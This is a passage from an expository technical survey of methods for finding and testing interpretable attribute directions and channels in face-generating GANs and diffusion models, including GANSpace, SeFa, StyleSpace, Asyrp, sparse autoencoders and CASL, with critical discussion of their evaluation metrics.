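A researcher who fits a direction to labels chooses the attribute in advance, and the calculation returns a direction for it whether or not the generator represents that attribute as a unit. In a search without labels, the researcher ranks the generator's directions by some mathematical property, moves faces along the top ones, and names each direction only after looking at the resulting images. A direction for ageing can therefore rank near the top without anyone having looked for it. But naming the directions still depends on the researcher's judgement, and people may keep only the ones they have words for.

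The impossibility theorem does not rule out this search, because the theorem concerns what can be determined from photographs alone, while these methods examine a generator whose arrangement of codes has already been fixed by training.

### Principal components of the codes

Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020), in *GANSpace*, applied principal component analysis, the method behind eigenfaces, to StyleGAN2's codes instead of to pixels. They drew a million random inputs $z$, ran each through the mapping network to get $w$, and computed the directions along which these codes vary most. If the columns of $V$ are these directions, then

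$$w' = w + Vx$$

gives the edited code, where $x$ lists how far to move along each component. The calculation uses no pictures and takes about two minutes on a desktop computer. It works in W but would be useless in Z, where the cloud of codes is round.

In the FFHQ model, the largest component mainly changed apparent gender. The second turned the head but also changed gender. To separate such effects, Härkönen and colleagues changed the code for only some of the layers. The second component turned the head with little other change when applied to only the first three layers. The fifth changed age, hairstyle and lighting, but mostly lighting when applied only from the sixth layer onwards. No component moved the face sideways or up and down, which is expected because the photographs were aligned.

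The first 100 components accounted for 85% of the variance in W and for nearly all the visible details of a face. The coordinates along the components were almost independent. Each had an entropy of 6.9 to 8.7 bits, and knowing one gave at most 0.3 bits of information about another. The distribution of each coordinate also had a single peak, so there was no separate cluster for, say, people with glasses.

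This fits poorly with Karras and colleagues' suggestion that W has an empty corner where long-haired men would be. A cloud with nearly independent, single-peaked coordinates has no obvious empty corners, although this check could miss a gap that doesn't line up with the coordinates. StyleGAN2's synthesis network may therefore have to handle many missing combinations of features itself.

Some of the edits fit this idea. A "wrinkles" direction aged adults but had no significant effect on a child's face, and directions for make-up had little effect on men. When Härkönen and colleagues combined a direction for masculinity with one for age, every combination worked except a masculine child. Wrinkles and make-up therefore fail the test of recombination, at least with these directions. Turning the head does well on the test of generality, because that direction worked on every face they tried.

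Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023), in *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*, confirmed that GANSpace edits can be highly entangled. They got better results with independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent coordinates and doesn't require the directions to be at right angles in the original space.

### Eigenvectors of the weights

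Another method needs neither sampled codes nor pictures. Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, call it SeFa, short for semantic factorization. Most generators begin by multiplying the code by a matrix of weights $A$ and adding a constant $b$. Moving the code by $\alpha n$ changes the result of this step as follows:

$$A(z + \alpha n) + b = (Az + b) + \alpha An$$

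The extra term $\alpha An$ is the same for every face. Shen and Zhou reasoned that the most important directions make this term largest, so they looked for the unit vectors $n$ that maximise $\|An\|^2$. These are the eigenvectors of $A^\top A$ with the largest eigenvalues.

Suppose, for example, that the code has two numbers and

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying by $A$ turns $(1, 1)$ into $(3, 3)$ but leaves $(1, -1)$ unchanged. SeFa ranks $(1, 1)$ first because $A$ stretches it three times as much as $(1, -1)$. The eigenvalues of $A^\top A$ are 9 and 1, the squares of the stretching factors 3 and 1.

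In StyleGAN, $A$ is the matrix that converts $w$ into styles, and one can stack the matrices of several layers and study them together. *OptGAN* (2022) argues that SeFa is approximately a principal component analysis of the weights, whereas GANSpace analyses the codes. Neither calculation accounts for what later layers do, so the same change in the styles could look different on different faces.

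Shen and Zhou compared SeFa with InterFaceGAN, which fits boundaries to labels, on a Progressive GAN trained on celebrity portraits. They moved 2,000 faces along each direction and measured how an attribute classifier's scores changed. The table shows the intended change and the largest side effect among pose, gender, age and glasses.

| Direction | InterFaceGAN: intended | InterFaceGAN: side effect | SeFa: intended | SeFa: side effect |
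|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | 0.53 | −0.09 (age) | 0.51 | −0.11 (gender) |
| Gender | 0.59 | 0.20 (age) | 0.55 | 0.46 (age) |
| Age | 0.50 | 0.35 (gender) | 0.34 | −0.25 (gender) |
| Glasses | 0.24 | 0.37 (gender) | 0.09 | 0.55 (gender) |

For pose, SeFa did about as well without labels as InterFaceGAN did with them. It mixed up age and gender more, possibly because its directions are always at right angles to each other. The labelled directions for age and gender in this kind of generator are only about 61 degrees apart (a cosine of 0.49), so SeFa cannot match both. If one SeFa direction lay halfway between age and gender, and another lay at right angles to it in the same plane, a unit step along the first would raise both scores by 0.86. A unit step along the second would raise one score by 0.50 and lower the other by 0.50. SeFa's scores have the same pattern of signs, so it may have found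 the right plane but the wrong axes, like the rotated coordinates for age and smile in the impossibility theorem.

SeFa found no separate direction for glasses. Its glasses and gender rows contain the same scores, so it apparently used a single direction for both. Shen and Zhou explain that glasses are too small a variation to maximise $\|An\|^2$. In StyleGAN, however, they found a direction that removed glasses from real portraits.

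### Directions that a second network can tell apart

Voynov and Babenko (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, used the pictures themselves. They kept the generator fixed and trained a set of directions together with a second network, the *reconstructor*. Each training example starts from a random code, moves it along one of the directions by a distance $\varepsilon$ between −6 and 6, and gives the reconstructor the pictures from before and after the move. The reconstructor has to identify the direction, $k$, and the distance. Training adjusts both the reconstructor and the directions to minimise

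$$L_{\text{class}}(k, \hat k) + 0.25\,|\varepsilon - \hat\varepsilon|$$

where $L_{\text{class}}$ penalises wrong guesses of the direction and the hats mark the reconstructor's answers.

Two directions that both age a face would be easy to confuse, so training favours directions whose changes look different. Without the second term, a direction could turn every face into the same picture, which would be easy to recognise but useless for editing.

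Voynov and Babenko learned 200 directions for Progressive GAN. The reconstructor identified the right direction 90% of the time, compared with 82% when the directions were single coordinates of the code and 60% when they were random. But a direction can be easy to recognise without corresponding to a facial attribute, for instance if it always changes the background.

### Bottleneck directions in diffusion models

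*Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2023) adapted this scheme to the bottleneck activations of diffusion models. Principal components of these activations also give interpretable directions. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* computed them separately at each denoising step, then joined the components of the same rank into one direction. In a model trained on CelebA, some of these directions changed pose, gender, age or smile. Random directions of the same length caused only minor changes, and longer random ones quickly ruined the picture.

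The smile was the only one of these components confined to one part of the face. To find other local changes, the researchers computed the Jacobian of the network's output with respect to the bottleneck activations for a single face. The directions with the largest singular values opened and closed the eyes or mouth, or raised the eyebrows. In the published examples, a direction found on one face had a similar effect on others. The principal components were harder to interpret in models of churches and bedrooms, so alignment probably helps a lot with faces.

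Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, used a different Jacobian, which measures how the bottleneck activations respond to changes in the noisy picture. They then edited the noisy picture at a single denoising step. Edits at the start of denoising changed broad qualities such as age, and later edits changed details such as facial expression. To reuse a direction on another face, they projected it onto that face's own leading directions. This worked consistently at the start but less well later, because the leading directions of different faces differed more by then.

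The two studies therefore disagree about how well detailed edits transfer between faces. The cause could be the different Jacobians or the choice of examples, since both studies judged the transferred edits mainly from example pictures. Directions found without labels can still reflect correlations in the data. Park and colleagues' beard direction turned a woman into a man, which they attribute to the rarity of bearded women in the training photographs. *Towards Controllable Image Generation through Representation-Conditioned Diffusion Models* (2026) also used principal components, in a diffusion model that receives a summary of the desired image, and found them less disentangled and interpretable than in GANs.

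### Attributes in the weights of many models

*Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models* (2024) treats whole models as data points. The researchers made about 65,000 copies of a text-to-image model based on Stable Diffusion and trained each copy further to depict one person, using artificial pictures based on a CelebA portrait. Each copy differed from the original by about 100,000 numbers, which the researchers reduced to 1,000 principal components. They called the resulting space *weights2weights*. A random point in this space gave a model of a new person, who shared some features with the nearest person in the training set but was not a copy.

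The researchers found the space itself without labels, but they used CelebA labels to find attribute directions in it, fitting linear classifiers much as InterFaceGAN does. Moving a model's weights along one of these directions changed the person in every picture the model then produced. After an edit that narrowed the eyes, the person's similarity to the original, as measured by a face-recognition network, was 0.72, compared with 0.52 when the researchers asked for narrow eyes in the text prompt instead. For gender, the figures were 0.45 and 0.39.

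Using more models brought the directions for correlated labels, such as "Male" and beard, closer to perpendicular. The paper treats this as a reduction in entanglement, although perpendicular directions can still have overlapping effects. The similarity scores are better evidence that the edits are selective. They suggest that attributes can correspond to directions in a model's weights as well as in its codes. But the base model was trained on captioned pictures of all kinds, so the result is weak evidence about what a network can learn from unlabelled portraits.

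### Three-dimensional shape

Nearly all these searches find a direction that turns the head. A generator could produce this effect in two ways. It might have learned what faces look like from various angles without relating the views to each other, or the views might all be consistent with one solid head. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Do 2D GANs Know 3D Shape?*, tested this by trying to recover the shape of a face from StyleGAN2, which had learned only from flat pictures:

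1. They took a face and assumed at first that its surface was an ellipsoid.
2. They rendered this crude shape from random viewpoints and under random lighting, which gave distorted pictures.
3. An encoder found a code in W for each distorted picture. The generator turned these codes into more natural faces with roughly the same changes in viewpoint and lighting.
4. They fitted a single depth map to all these faces at once, along with the face's colours and the viewpoint and lighting of each picture. They used the improved shape as the starting point for the next round, and ran four rounds in all.

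Step 4 tests whether the generator keeps the face's shape consistent as the head turns. If it changed the nose and cheeks in unrelated ways, no single depth map would fit all the views.

Pan and colleagues measured accuracy on pictures rendered from a 3D face model, for which the true depth is known. Their method's depth error was 0.756 (in hundredths, after correcting for overall scale), compared with 1.978 for always guessing the average shape and 0.419 for a network trained on the true depths. On photographs, the method recovered details such as wrinkles, but there was no known true shape to compare them with.

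Some of this accuracy came from the method's assumption that faces are roughly symmetric, and without it the error rose to 1.023. Starting from a flat surface instead of an ellipsoid gave an error of 1.021, still about half that of the average shape. An earlier method that learned shape directly from the pictures without a GAN reached 0.807, which suggests that much of the information about depth is available in the pictures themselves. The GAN result shows that the generator preserves enough of this information for an outside network to reconstruct a face, but not that the generator contains a depth map.

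Turning a head also preserves its identity only approximately. Pan and colleagues rotated 100 faces from 20 degrees on one side to 20 degrees on the other and measured the change in identity as the angle between ArcFace's descriptions of the faces. The average was 28.9 degrees when they rendered the recovered 3D shape and 39.9 degrees when the generator produced the rotated faces. GANSpace and SeFa did slightly worse, at 41.2 and 41.8 degrees. The generator's views of a head fit together fairly well in three dimensions, so it has learned more than surface patterns, but rendering a rigid 3D shape preserves identity better.

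### Where the methods agree

GANSpace, SeFa, the bottleneck components and the eigenvectors of the image metric define importance differently, but all find pose, gender and age. These attributes are therefore unlikely to be artefacts of one calculation, although all the criteria favour large changes. The methods differ more on small or rare features. Glasses are sometimes missing from the results, and eye movements appeared only in the analysis of single faces.

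The methods also differ in how cleanly they separate attributes, but it is hard to say which is best. On a StyleGAN trained on FFHQ, Shen and Zhou found that people preferred SeFa's edits to GANSpace's 59% of the time. They also thought that SeFa preserved identity better when turning the head. Pan and colleagues' measurements do not support this, since the two methods scored almost the same.

### The naming problem

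A long enough list of directions will by chance contain some that people can name. With GANSpace, a StyleGAN2 with 512 components and 18 layers allows $512 \times 171 = 87{,}552$ combinations of a component with an unbroken range of layers. One of Härkönen and colleagues' edits changes hair colour by applying the eleventh component to two layers. They found such edits with an interactive program, and searched by hand for the ones they compared with directions fitted to labels. A few dozen successes among so many candidates would not be surprising. The first few components are better evidence, because the method fixes their order before anyone looks at a face.

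Counting how many directions people can interpret avoids this kind of selection. Voynov and Babenko asked 11 people with a background in machine learning or computer vision to judge every direction in a set, using ten random codes. A direction counted as interpretable if it worked consistently and changed a single, easily understood thing. The table gives the average share of interpretable directions.

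| Pictures | Random directions | Single coordinates | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.47 |
| Anime faces | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| Celebrity photographs | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Many kinds of object (BigGAN) | 0.19 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

For photographs of faces, the learned directions did no better than random ones, at 30% and 29%. Similarly, participants in Wang and Ponce's study found random directions about as easy to describe as the fastest ones. People may be so used to reading faces that they can name almost any change. Alternatively, so few directions may have a strong effect that a random direction's effect comes mostly from those few. In either case, being able to name a direction is weak evidence that the generator represents it as a unit.

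The comparison with random directions gave a different result for the bottleneck activations, where random directions of the same length had little effect. That makes the principal components there more impressive, but the evidence is example pictures rather than a count.

Shen and Zhou also had ten annotators judge the top 50 SeFa directions from each of three groups of layers. For anime faces, the annotators judged 12, 26 and 38 directions meaningful, or about half of the 150. (The table's caption seems to swap this count with the number of directions that changed the picture noticeably, since as written it gives more meaningful directions than noticeable ones.) The proportion may be different for photographs.

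Recent methods use other models to name the attributes they find. *SCALEX* (2025) criticises Jacobian methods and principal components for relying on manual inspection, which makes large studies impractical. Gandikota, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SliderSpace*, generated about 5,000 pictures from one text prompt and described them with CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. They computed the principal components of these descriptions and trained a small add-on to the generator for each component. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then named the directions from pairs of pictures. *ELROND* (2026) also looks for directions in diffusion models, but applies principal component analysis or a sparse autoencoder to gradients. Sun, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *GeoNaviDiff*, group single style channels in StyleGAN2 that have similar effects, and use a vision-language model to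 discard the groups that don't look meaningful. They then train a network to reproduce the remaining edits in a diffusion model's bottleneck.

These methods make naming faster, but the models that do it learned from human descriptions and are likely to miss much the same features that people miss. CLIP also affects the search before any naming begins, because SliderSpace ranks directions by how much they change CLIP's description of a picture. A generator might well use a regular combination of lighting, skin texture and face shape that has no name, and a filter like this would discard it.

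A search without labels can find attributes that nobody thought to label. Voynov and Babenko found a direction in BigGAN that removes the background and leaves the object in place. SeFa produced directions in Progressive GAN that run through several hairstyles, a range that a yes-or-no label could not describe.

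## Changing single channels and internal activations

Moving along a direction in W changes thousands of settings inside the generator at once, so it cannot show whether the generator represents an attribute such as age as a unit. Changing the settings one at a time can help determine this.

### Predictive and causal evidence

A boundary that sorts faces by age shows only that some internal numbers vary with age, which is predictive evidence. Changing one of those numbers and looking at the picture gives causal evidence. Suppose one channel produces glasses and another produces wrinkles, and older people in the training photographs often wear glasses. Both channels will tend to be high for older faces, so either would help predict age. But raising the glasses channel on a young face adds glasses and leaves the skin smooth. The boundary could not reveal this difference because it was based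 only on codes in which the two channels rose and fell together.

Internal features can predict a picture's layout without controlling it, as Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) found in Stable Diffusion in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*. At the first denoising step, the features predicted only roughly where each object would be in the finished picture (an overlap of 0.26, where 1 is perfect). Yet amplifying an object's features in one quarter of the picture, and suppressing them elsewhere, moved the object to that quarter. Halfway through denoising, the predictions were more accurate, but the same kind of intervention no longer moved anything. By then the features probably only reflected a layout already present in the noisy picture.

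A failed intervention does not prove that a feature is unused. The denoising network has skip connections, which carry values past the bottleneck, and Tinaz and colleagues suspect that information can bypass an intervention this way. A successful intervention does not prove that the feature is responsible either, because any large disturbance might alter the picture. *D-Scope* (2026), which studies artistic styles in diffusion models, controls for this by suppressing the feature for a different style, with the same prompt and starting noise. If this has the same effect, the effect isn't specific to the original feature.

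### Comparing Z, W and S

Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, studied the style channels of StyleGAN2. Its generator converts the 512 numbers of $w$ into 9,088 styles. Of these, 6,048 each scale one feature map, and the other 3,040 act in the steps that turn feature maps into colours. They compared this space, S, with Z and W on three measures that Eastwood and Williams had proposed in 2018:

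- *Disentanglement* is high if each coordinate of the code relates to only one attribute.
- *Completeness* is high if each attribute relates to only one coordinate.
- *Informativeness* is the accuracy with which the code predicts the attributes.

The calculation trains a model to predict each attribute from the code, and records how much each prediction relies on each coordinate. If $p_{ij}$ is the share of coordinate $i$'s importance that goes to attribute $j$, and there are $K$ attributes, the disentanglement of that coordinate is

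$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{K} p_{ij}\log_K p_{ij}$$

A coordinate's score is 1 if the coordinate matters for only one attribute and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The overall score averages these scores, giving more weight to important coordinates. Completeness uses the same formula with coordinates and attributes swapped.

Wu and colleagues generated 500,000 faces and scored them with 40 classifiers for the CelebA attributes. They kept the 31 attributes that were neither very rare nor nearly universal. For each one, they used the 2% of faces with the highest scores and the 2% with the lowest.

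| Space | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| W | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| S | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

With 31 attributes, a coordinate that served two of them equally would still score 0.80. The average of 0.75 for S is equivalent to each channel serving about 2.4 attributes equally, compared with about 5 per coordinate in W and 11 in Z. The completeness scores are equivalent to each attribute being spread evenly over about 3 coordinates in S, 15 in W and 140 in Z. So S comes much closer than W to one channel per attribute, but does not reach it. Some overlap is unavoidable because attributes such as wearing lipstick and being male are correlated.

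W and S are expected to be nearly tied in informativeness, because the generator computes the styles from $w$ with a fixed linear formula, so S cannot contain information that W lacks. The two spaces differ in how they arrange that information. Having more coordinates does not fully explain S's advantage. Wu and colleagues also tested W+, in which each layer receives its own $w$, for a total of 9,216 numbers. On a separate set of images, W+ scored 0.54 for disentanglement and 0.64 for completeness, compared with 0.63 and 0.81 for S.

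They attribute the difference to how the numbers enter the network. One number in W+ affects every style in a layer, while one style scales a single feature map. Single feature maps are probably also natural units because the network applies its activation function to each map separately. Rotating the maps into new combinations would therefore change what the network computes, so the rotations from the impossibility theorem, which are harmless in Z, are not harmless for feature maps.

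All three scores are predictive, however. They show that individual channels line up with attributes, and not what happens when a channel changes.

### Channels that act on one part of the face

To find out which part of the picture each channel affects, Wu and colleagues used gradients, which measure how the picture would respond to a tiny change in the channel:

1. They generated a face and computed a *gradient map* for every channel. This is a grid of 32 by 32 squares that records how strongly each part of the picture would respond.
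2. A segmentation network, which labels the parts of an image, marked the squares belonging to the hair, mouth, clothes and so on.
3. For each region $M$, they took the same number of squares as the region contains, choosing those with the strongest response. If $G$ is this set of squares, the overlap score is $|G \cap M| / |M|^2$. Squaring the size of the region favours small regions. With 80% overlap, a region of 10 squares scores 0.08 and one of 200 squares scores 0.004.
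4. They repeated this for 1,000 faces. A channel counted as local if the same region scored highest on most faces, and if the runner-up came top no more than half as often.

By this standard, 1,871 (30.9%) of the 6,048 channels that scale feature maps were local. Most of them acted on clothes (34.9%) or hair (21%), and most were in the middle layers. None of the 3,040 colour channels was local. Changing the colour channels altered colours without affecting shape or particular facial attributes.

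Single channels can control small details of a facial feature. Wu and colleagues illustrate four ear channels, which separately control the ear's visibility, its shape and the presence of an earring. CelebA has no labels for the visibility or shape of an ear, so a search based on its labels could not have targeted those details.

Not every local channel has a recognisable effect. Wu and colleagues inspected the 20 most local channels in each of nine regions and judged 103 of the 180 (57%) meaningful. Among the top five in each region, they judged 37 of 45 (82%) meaningful. These were their own subjective judgements, and they note that some of the channels may have similar effects.

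Alignment may also make the channels look more specialised than they are. A channel that always altered the patch where the mouth sits in aligned portraits could be mistaken for a mouth channel. Under the same test, fewer channels were local for cars (15.3%) and bedrooms (7.8%), whose parts vary more in position. This fits the explanation, though the car and bedroom models differ from the face model in other ways.

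### Finding an attribute's channels from a few faces

A second method starts from example faces, such as 20 people with grey hair. For each example, it expresses every channel as a deviation from the channel's average over all generated faces, in standard deviations. If these deviations have mean $\mu_u$ and spread $\sigma_u$ for channel $u$, the channel's relevance is

$$\theta_u = \frac{|\mu_u|}{\sigma_u}$$

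A channel that is unusual in the same way in all the examples gets a high score. If the mean deviation is 2, for instance, a spread of 0.5 gives a score of 4, and a spread of 2 gives a score of 1. The method doesn't need examples without the attribute. This is useful for a trait like blond hair, since the alternatives include every other colour.

Wu and colleagues dropped 14 CelebA labels as too rare, too subjective or too ordinary, then used 1,000 examples for each of the remaining 26 attributes to rank channels. They changed the 30 highest-ranked channels by hand to see what each one did. For 16 attributes, at least one channel changed the attribute cleanly, and for 14 of these the top-ranked channel did so. The manual check was necessary because the ranking only measures how well a channel predicts an attribute, so it can pick up channels for correlated attributes. For grey hair, Wu and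 colleagues list glasses, gender, wrinkles and beards as related attributes.

The method still usually worked with far fewer examples. For smiling, sideburns and grey hair, the researchers drew random sets of 10, 20 or 30 faces and counted a success if the top five channels included one they had already verified. With 20 faces, the success rate was above 92% when they considered only channels that act on the relevant part of the face. InterFaceGAN uses thousands of examples.

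"Young" is one of the 10 attributes that have no clean channel of their own. Wrinkles, glasses and grey hair do have separate channels, and Wu and colleagues conclude that making a face look younger requires changing several of them. An age direction in W is therefore better understood as a bundle of changes than as a single representation of age. However, failing to find a channel doesn't prove that none exists. The search from examples found none for arched or bushy eyebrows, but the gradient maps found one for each.

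In *Motion Transfer-Enhanced StyleGAN for Generating Diverse Macaque Facial Expressions* (2025), Igaue, Correia-Caeiro and colleagues trained StyleGAN2 on macaque faces and found that this model, too, had style channels for particular mouth and eye movements. They had enlarged the training set by transferring movements from animated videos to still photographs. The same expressions therefore appeared on many individuals, which probably made it easier for the network to separate expression from identity.

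### Measuring side effects

To measure whether an edit changes more than it should, Wu and colleagues introduced *Attribute Dependency*. They edit a face until the classifier score for the target attribute $t$ has changed by a fixed amount, then measure how much the scores for the other $k$ attributes have changed:

$$\text{mean-AD} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \neq t} \frac{\Delta l_i}{\sigma(l_i)}\right]$$

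Here $\Delta l_i$ is the change in the score for attribute $i$, and $\sigma(l_i)$ is that score's standard deviation across generated faces. Lower values mean smaller side effects. A second version, max-AD, takes the largest side effect instead of the average. Holding the change in the target attribute constant prevents a method from scoring well just by making weak edits.

Single-channel edits to gender, grey hair and lipstick had lower Attribute Dependency than GANSpace or InterFaceGAN edits at every edit strength. They also changed identity less, as measured by a face-recognition network. But each of these attributes has its own clean channel, so the test favours single-channel edits. An attribute like "Young" would have been a harder test.

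The classifiers also limit the measure. Wu and colleagues found that their lipstick classifier could fail to recognise lipstick on a man, so they used changes in the classifier's score instead of yes-or-no answers. As a control, they regenerated faces with the same code but different noise inputs, because tiny differences in hair or background shift the scores slightly.

All the styles come from $w$, so changing one channel while keeping the other 9,087 fixed creates a combination that training almost certainly never produced. The result usually still looks like a normal face, but some combinations look unnatural. When Wu and colleagues fitted codes to real photographs, fitting the styles directly reproduced the photographs best but gave the most unnatural results after editing. Fitting $w$ reproduced the photographs least accurately but gave the most natural results after editing.

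### Shifting the bottleneck of a diffusion model

Diffusion models have no style channels, but researchers can change their bottleneck activations. In *Diffusion Models already have a Semantic Latent Space*, Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022) did this with a method called Asyrp, short for asymmetric reverse process. It leaves the trained model unchanged and learns a shift $\Delta h$ that produces a chosen attribute when added to the bottleneck activations. Training uses CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions, instead of labels. For example, the shift is trained to change the picture in the way that "smiling face" differs from "face", with a penalty for unnecessary changes to the pixels.

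The asymmetry solves a practical problem. Without added noise, a denoising step from $x_t$ to $x_{t-1}$ combines an estimate of the clean picture, $P_t$, with a term that points back towards the noise:

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,P_t + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\epsilon, \qquad P_t = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

Both parts contain the predicted noise $\epsilon$, but with opposite signs. Suppose $\bar\alpha_t = 0.50$ and $\bar\alpha_{t-1} = 0.52$, and the shift changes the predicted noise by $\Delta\epsilon$. This changes the next picture by $-0.721\,\Delta\epsilon$ through $P_t$ and by $+0.693\,\Delta\epsilon$ through the other part, so only $-0.028\,\Delta\epsilon$ remains. Asyrp applies the shift to $P_t$ alone, which makes its effect about 25 times larger in this example.

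The method edits only during the early, noisy part of denoising. Sun and colleagues explain that the model then continues normally for a while and adds a little fresh noise at each of the last steps. Kwon and colleagues introduced this last stage to improve picture quality.

They report that the bottleneck has four useful properties. The same shift has much the same effect on different faces (*homogeneity*), and a larger shift gives a larger change (*linearity*). Moderate random shifts still give realistic pictures (*robustness*), and a shift works similarly at different denoising steps (*consistency across timesteps*). Homogeneity is directly relevant to the test of generality. Independence is more doubtful, because when He, Xiong and colleagues later scaled Asyrp's smile shift up and down, the person's identity, hairstyle and apparent gender changed too.

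### Sparse autoencoders

A learned shift moves the whole bottleneck at once, so it has the same weakness as a direction in W. Changing single neurons is not a good alternative, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that tries to separate them. It rewrites a list of activations $h$ as a combination of a few features from a much larger set:

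$$s = \operatorname{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b)\big), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,s + b$$

TopK keeps the largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training makes the reconstruction $\hat h$ as close as possible to $h$. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is then a direction in the bottleneck, and a researcher can strengthen or weaken one feature without changing the others.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied this to a diffusion model of CelebA portraits that produced about three men for every seven women. They wanted to balance the numbers of men and women by changing a few features, and compared two ways of choosing them. The first picks the most active features. The second, *attribution*, trains a small classifier to recognise gender from the internal features, raises the features gradually from a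 baseline to their actual values, and adds up each one's contribution to the classifier's output. They also tried both methods on single neurons. An imbalance of 0 means equal numbers of men and women.

| Units changed | How chosen | Imbalance | Fréchet inception distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.226 | 33.38 |
| Neurons | Most active | 0.190 | 34.27 |
| Sparse features | Most active | 0.303 | 32.70 |
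| Neurons | Attribution | 0.072 | 41.68 |
| Sparse features | Attribution | 0.002 | 31.93 |

Changing the most active sparse features made the gender imbalance worse, so strong activity was a poor guide to what a feature does. Choosing features by attribution worked much better. But attribution still relies on a classifier that takes the activations as input, so only the change in the generated faces shows that the chosen features influence gender.

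Shifting the whole bottleneck, as Asyrp does, also did well on this test, with an imbalance of 0.003 and slightly better picture quality than using sparse features. Sparse features are more useful for seeing which visual traits contribute to an attribute. Several contributed to gender, including one for short hair and one for a moustache. A feature for a face turned sideways contributed to both gender and age, because that pose was common in the model's pictures of older men. The pose has little to do with being old or male, and measuring only the final balance would not have revealed its contribution.

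### CASL

Features from a sparse autoencoder come without names. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *CASL*, published in January 2026, use supervision to match them to attributes:

1. They train a sparse autoencoder on a face diffusion model's bottleneck, an 8 by 8 grid with 512 numbers at each position. The autoencoder rewrites each set of 512 numbers using 65,536 possible features, most of which are inactive.
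2. For each attribute, they learn a linear map from the features $z$ to a shift, $\Delta h = W_\Delta z + b_\Delta$. They train it on 1,000 photographs, using CLIP in the same way as Asyrp.
3. They select the feature with the largest weights in $W_\Delta$.
4. They multiply the feature's value by a chosen strength, convert the result into a shift with $W_\Delta$, and add this to the bottleneck during the noisier half of denoising.

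To score the edits, they define the *Editing Precision Ratio* (EPR). It divides the average change in the classifier score for the target attribute by the average change in the scores for all the others:

$$\text{EPR} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{target}}}{\Delta_{\text{non-target}} + 10^{-8}}$$

The tiny constant only prevents division by zero. An EPR of 4 means that the target score changed four times as much as the average other score. This average can hide large changes in a few scores. If 3 of the 39 other CelebA scores changed as much as the target and the rest did not change, the EPR would still be 13. EPR also does not correct for some scores varying more than others, as Attribute Dependency does.

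The table compares CASL with Asyrp and with the best of four other editing methods. Identity is the similarity between the ArcFace embeddings of the face before and after the edit (1 means identical).

| Attribute | EPR: CASL | EPR: Asyrp | EPR: best other | Identity: CASL | Identity: Asyrp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 4.47 | 3.20 | 3.36 | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| Beard | 2.16 | 1.74 | 2.06 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
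| Young | 1.82 | 1.69 | 1.54 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Blond hair | 1.39 | 1.17 | 1.30 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Big nose | 1.06 | 0.94 | 1.04 | 0.76 | 0.46 |

CASL has the highest EPR in every row, but each figure comes from only 32 faces per attribute, and the scores vary widely from face to face. For smiling, the spread is ±2.32 for CASL and ±2.18 for Asyrp. If these are standard deviations, the difference between the two averages is a little over twice its standard error. For a big nose, CASL's lead over the next-best method is far too small to be meaningful.

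The ranking for smiling also depends on the classifier. When He and colleagues repeated the measurement with three others, Asyrp scored higher than CASL with two (3.49 to 3.24 and 3.74 to 3.63) and tied with it at 2.37 with the third. SwiftEdit, a text-guided editor, beat CASL with all three. CASL's improvement over Asyrp in preserving identity is more convincing, because the identity measure doesn't use the attribute classifiers and the improvement appears in every row. CASL's smiles also matched the text description as well as Asyrp's did, so weaker edits probably don't fully explain the improvement. A method that moves activations across a boundary preserved identity as well as CASL for smiling (0.56), but its EPR was only 1.23.

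Treating these edits as evidence about the feature has a more basic problem. The sparse autoencoder's own decoder gives each feature's direction in the bottleneck, but CASL instead uses the direction in $W_\Delta$, which was trained to add smiles. The feature sets where on the grid the shift applies and how strong it is. A successful edit therefore shows that the learned shift produces a smile, but the feature itself might have a different effect. Repeating the edits with the decoder's direction would test the feature more directly.

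### Whether one unit is one concept

A smile involves the cheeks and eyes as well as the mouth, so it is unclear which unit should count as the smile, as He and colleagues point out. In their tests, using more features improved prediction but not control. The top feature alone identified smiling faces with 67% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, and the top 16 together reached 99%, but editing with more features lowered the EPR. Information about smiling is thus spread over many features, some of which probably also affect other things.

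StyleGAN2 has a single channel for smiling. It scales a feature map of 16 by 16 squares, each covering 64 by 64 pixels of the finished portrait. This is far too coarse to draw teeth or the creases around the eyes, so later layers must add them. The channel can start a smile, but most of what the network has learned about how a smile looks must be in other parts of it.

The channels also don't match the labels one to one. One channel controls both black and blond hair, presumably by making hair darker or lighter. Four channels, all in the 8 by 8 layers, control glasses, which fits the finding that copying the coarse styles from one face to another transfers eyeglasses. Eight channels control bangs, each producing a different style, and three of these also control a receding hairline. *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found a different mismatch in a network that analyses images instead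 of generating them. Features that seemed to represent "male" or "female" actually represented "human and male" or "human and female", so removing them also removed information about hair.

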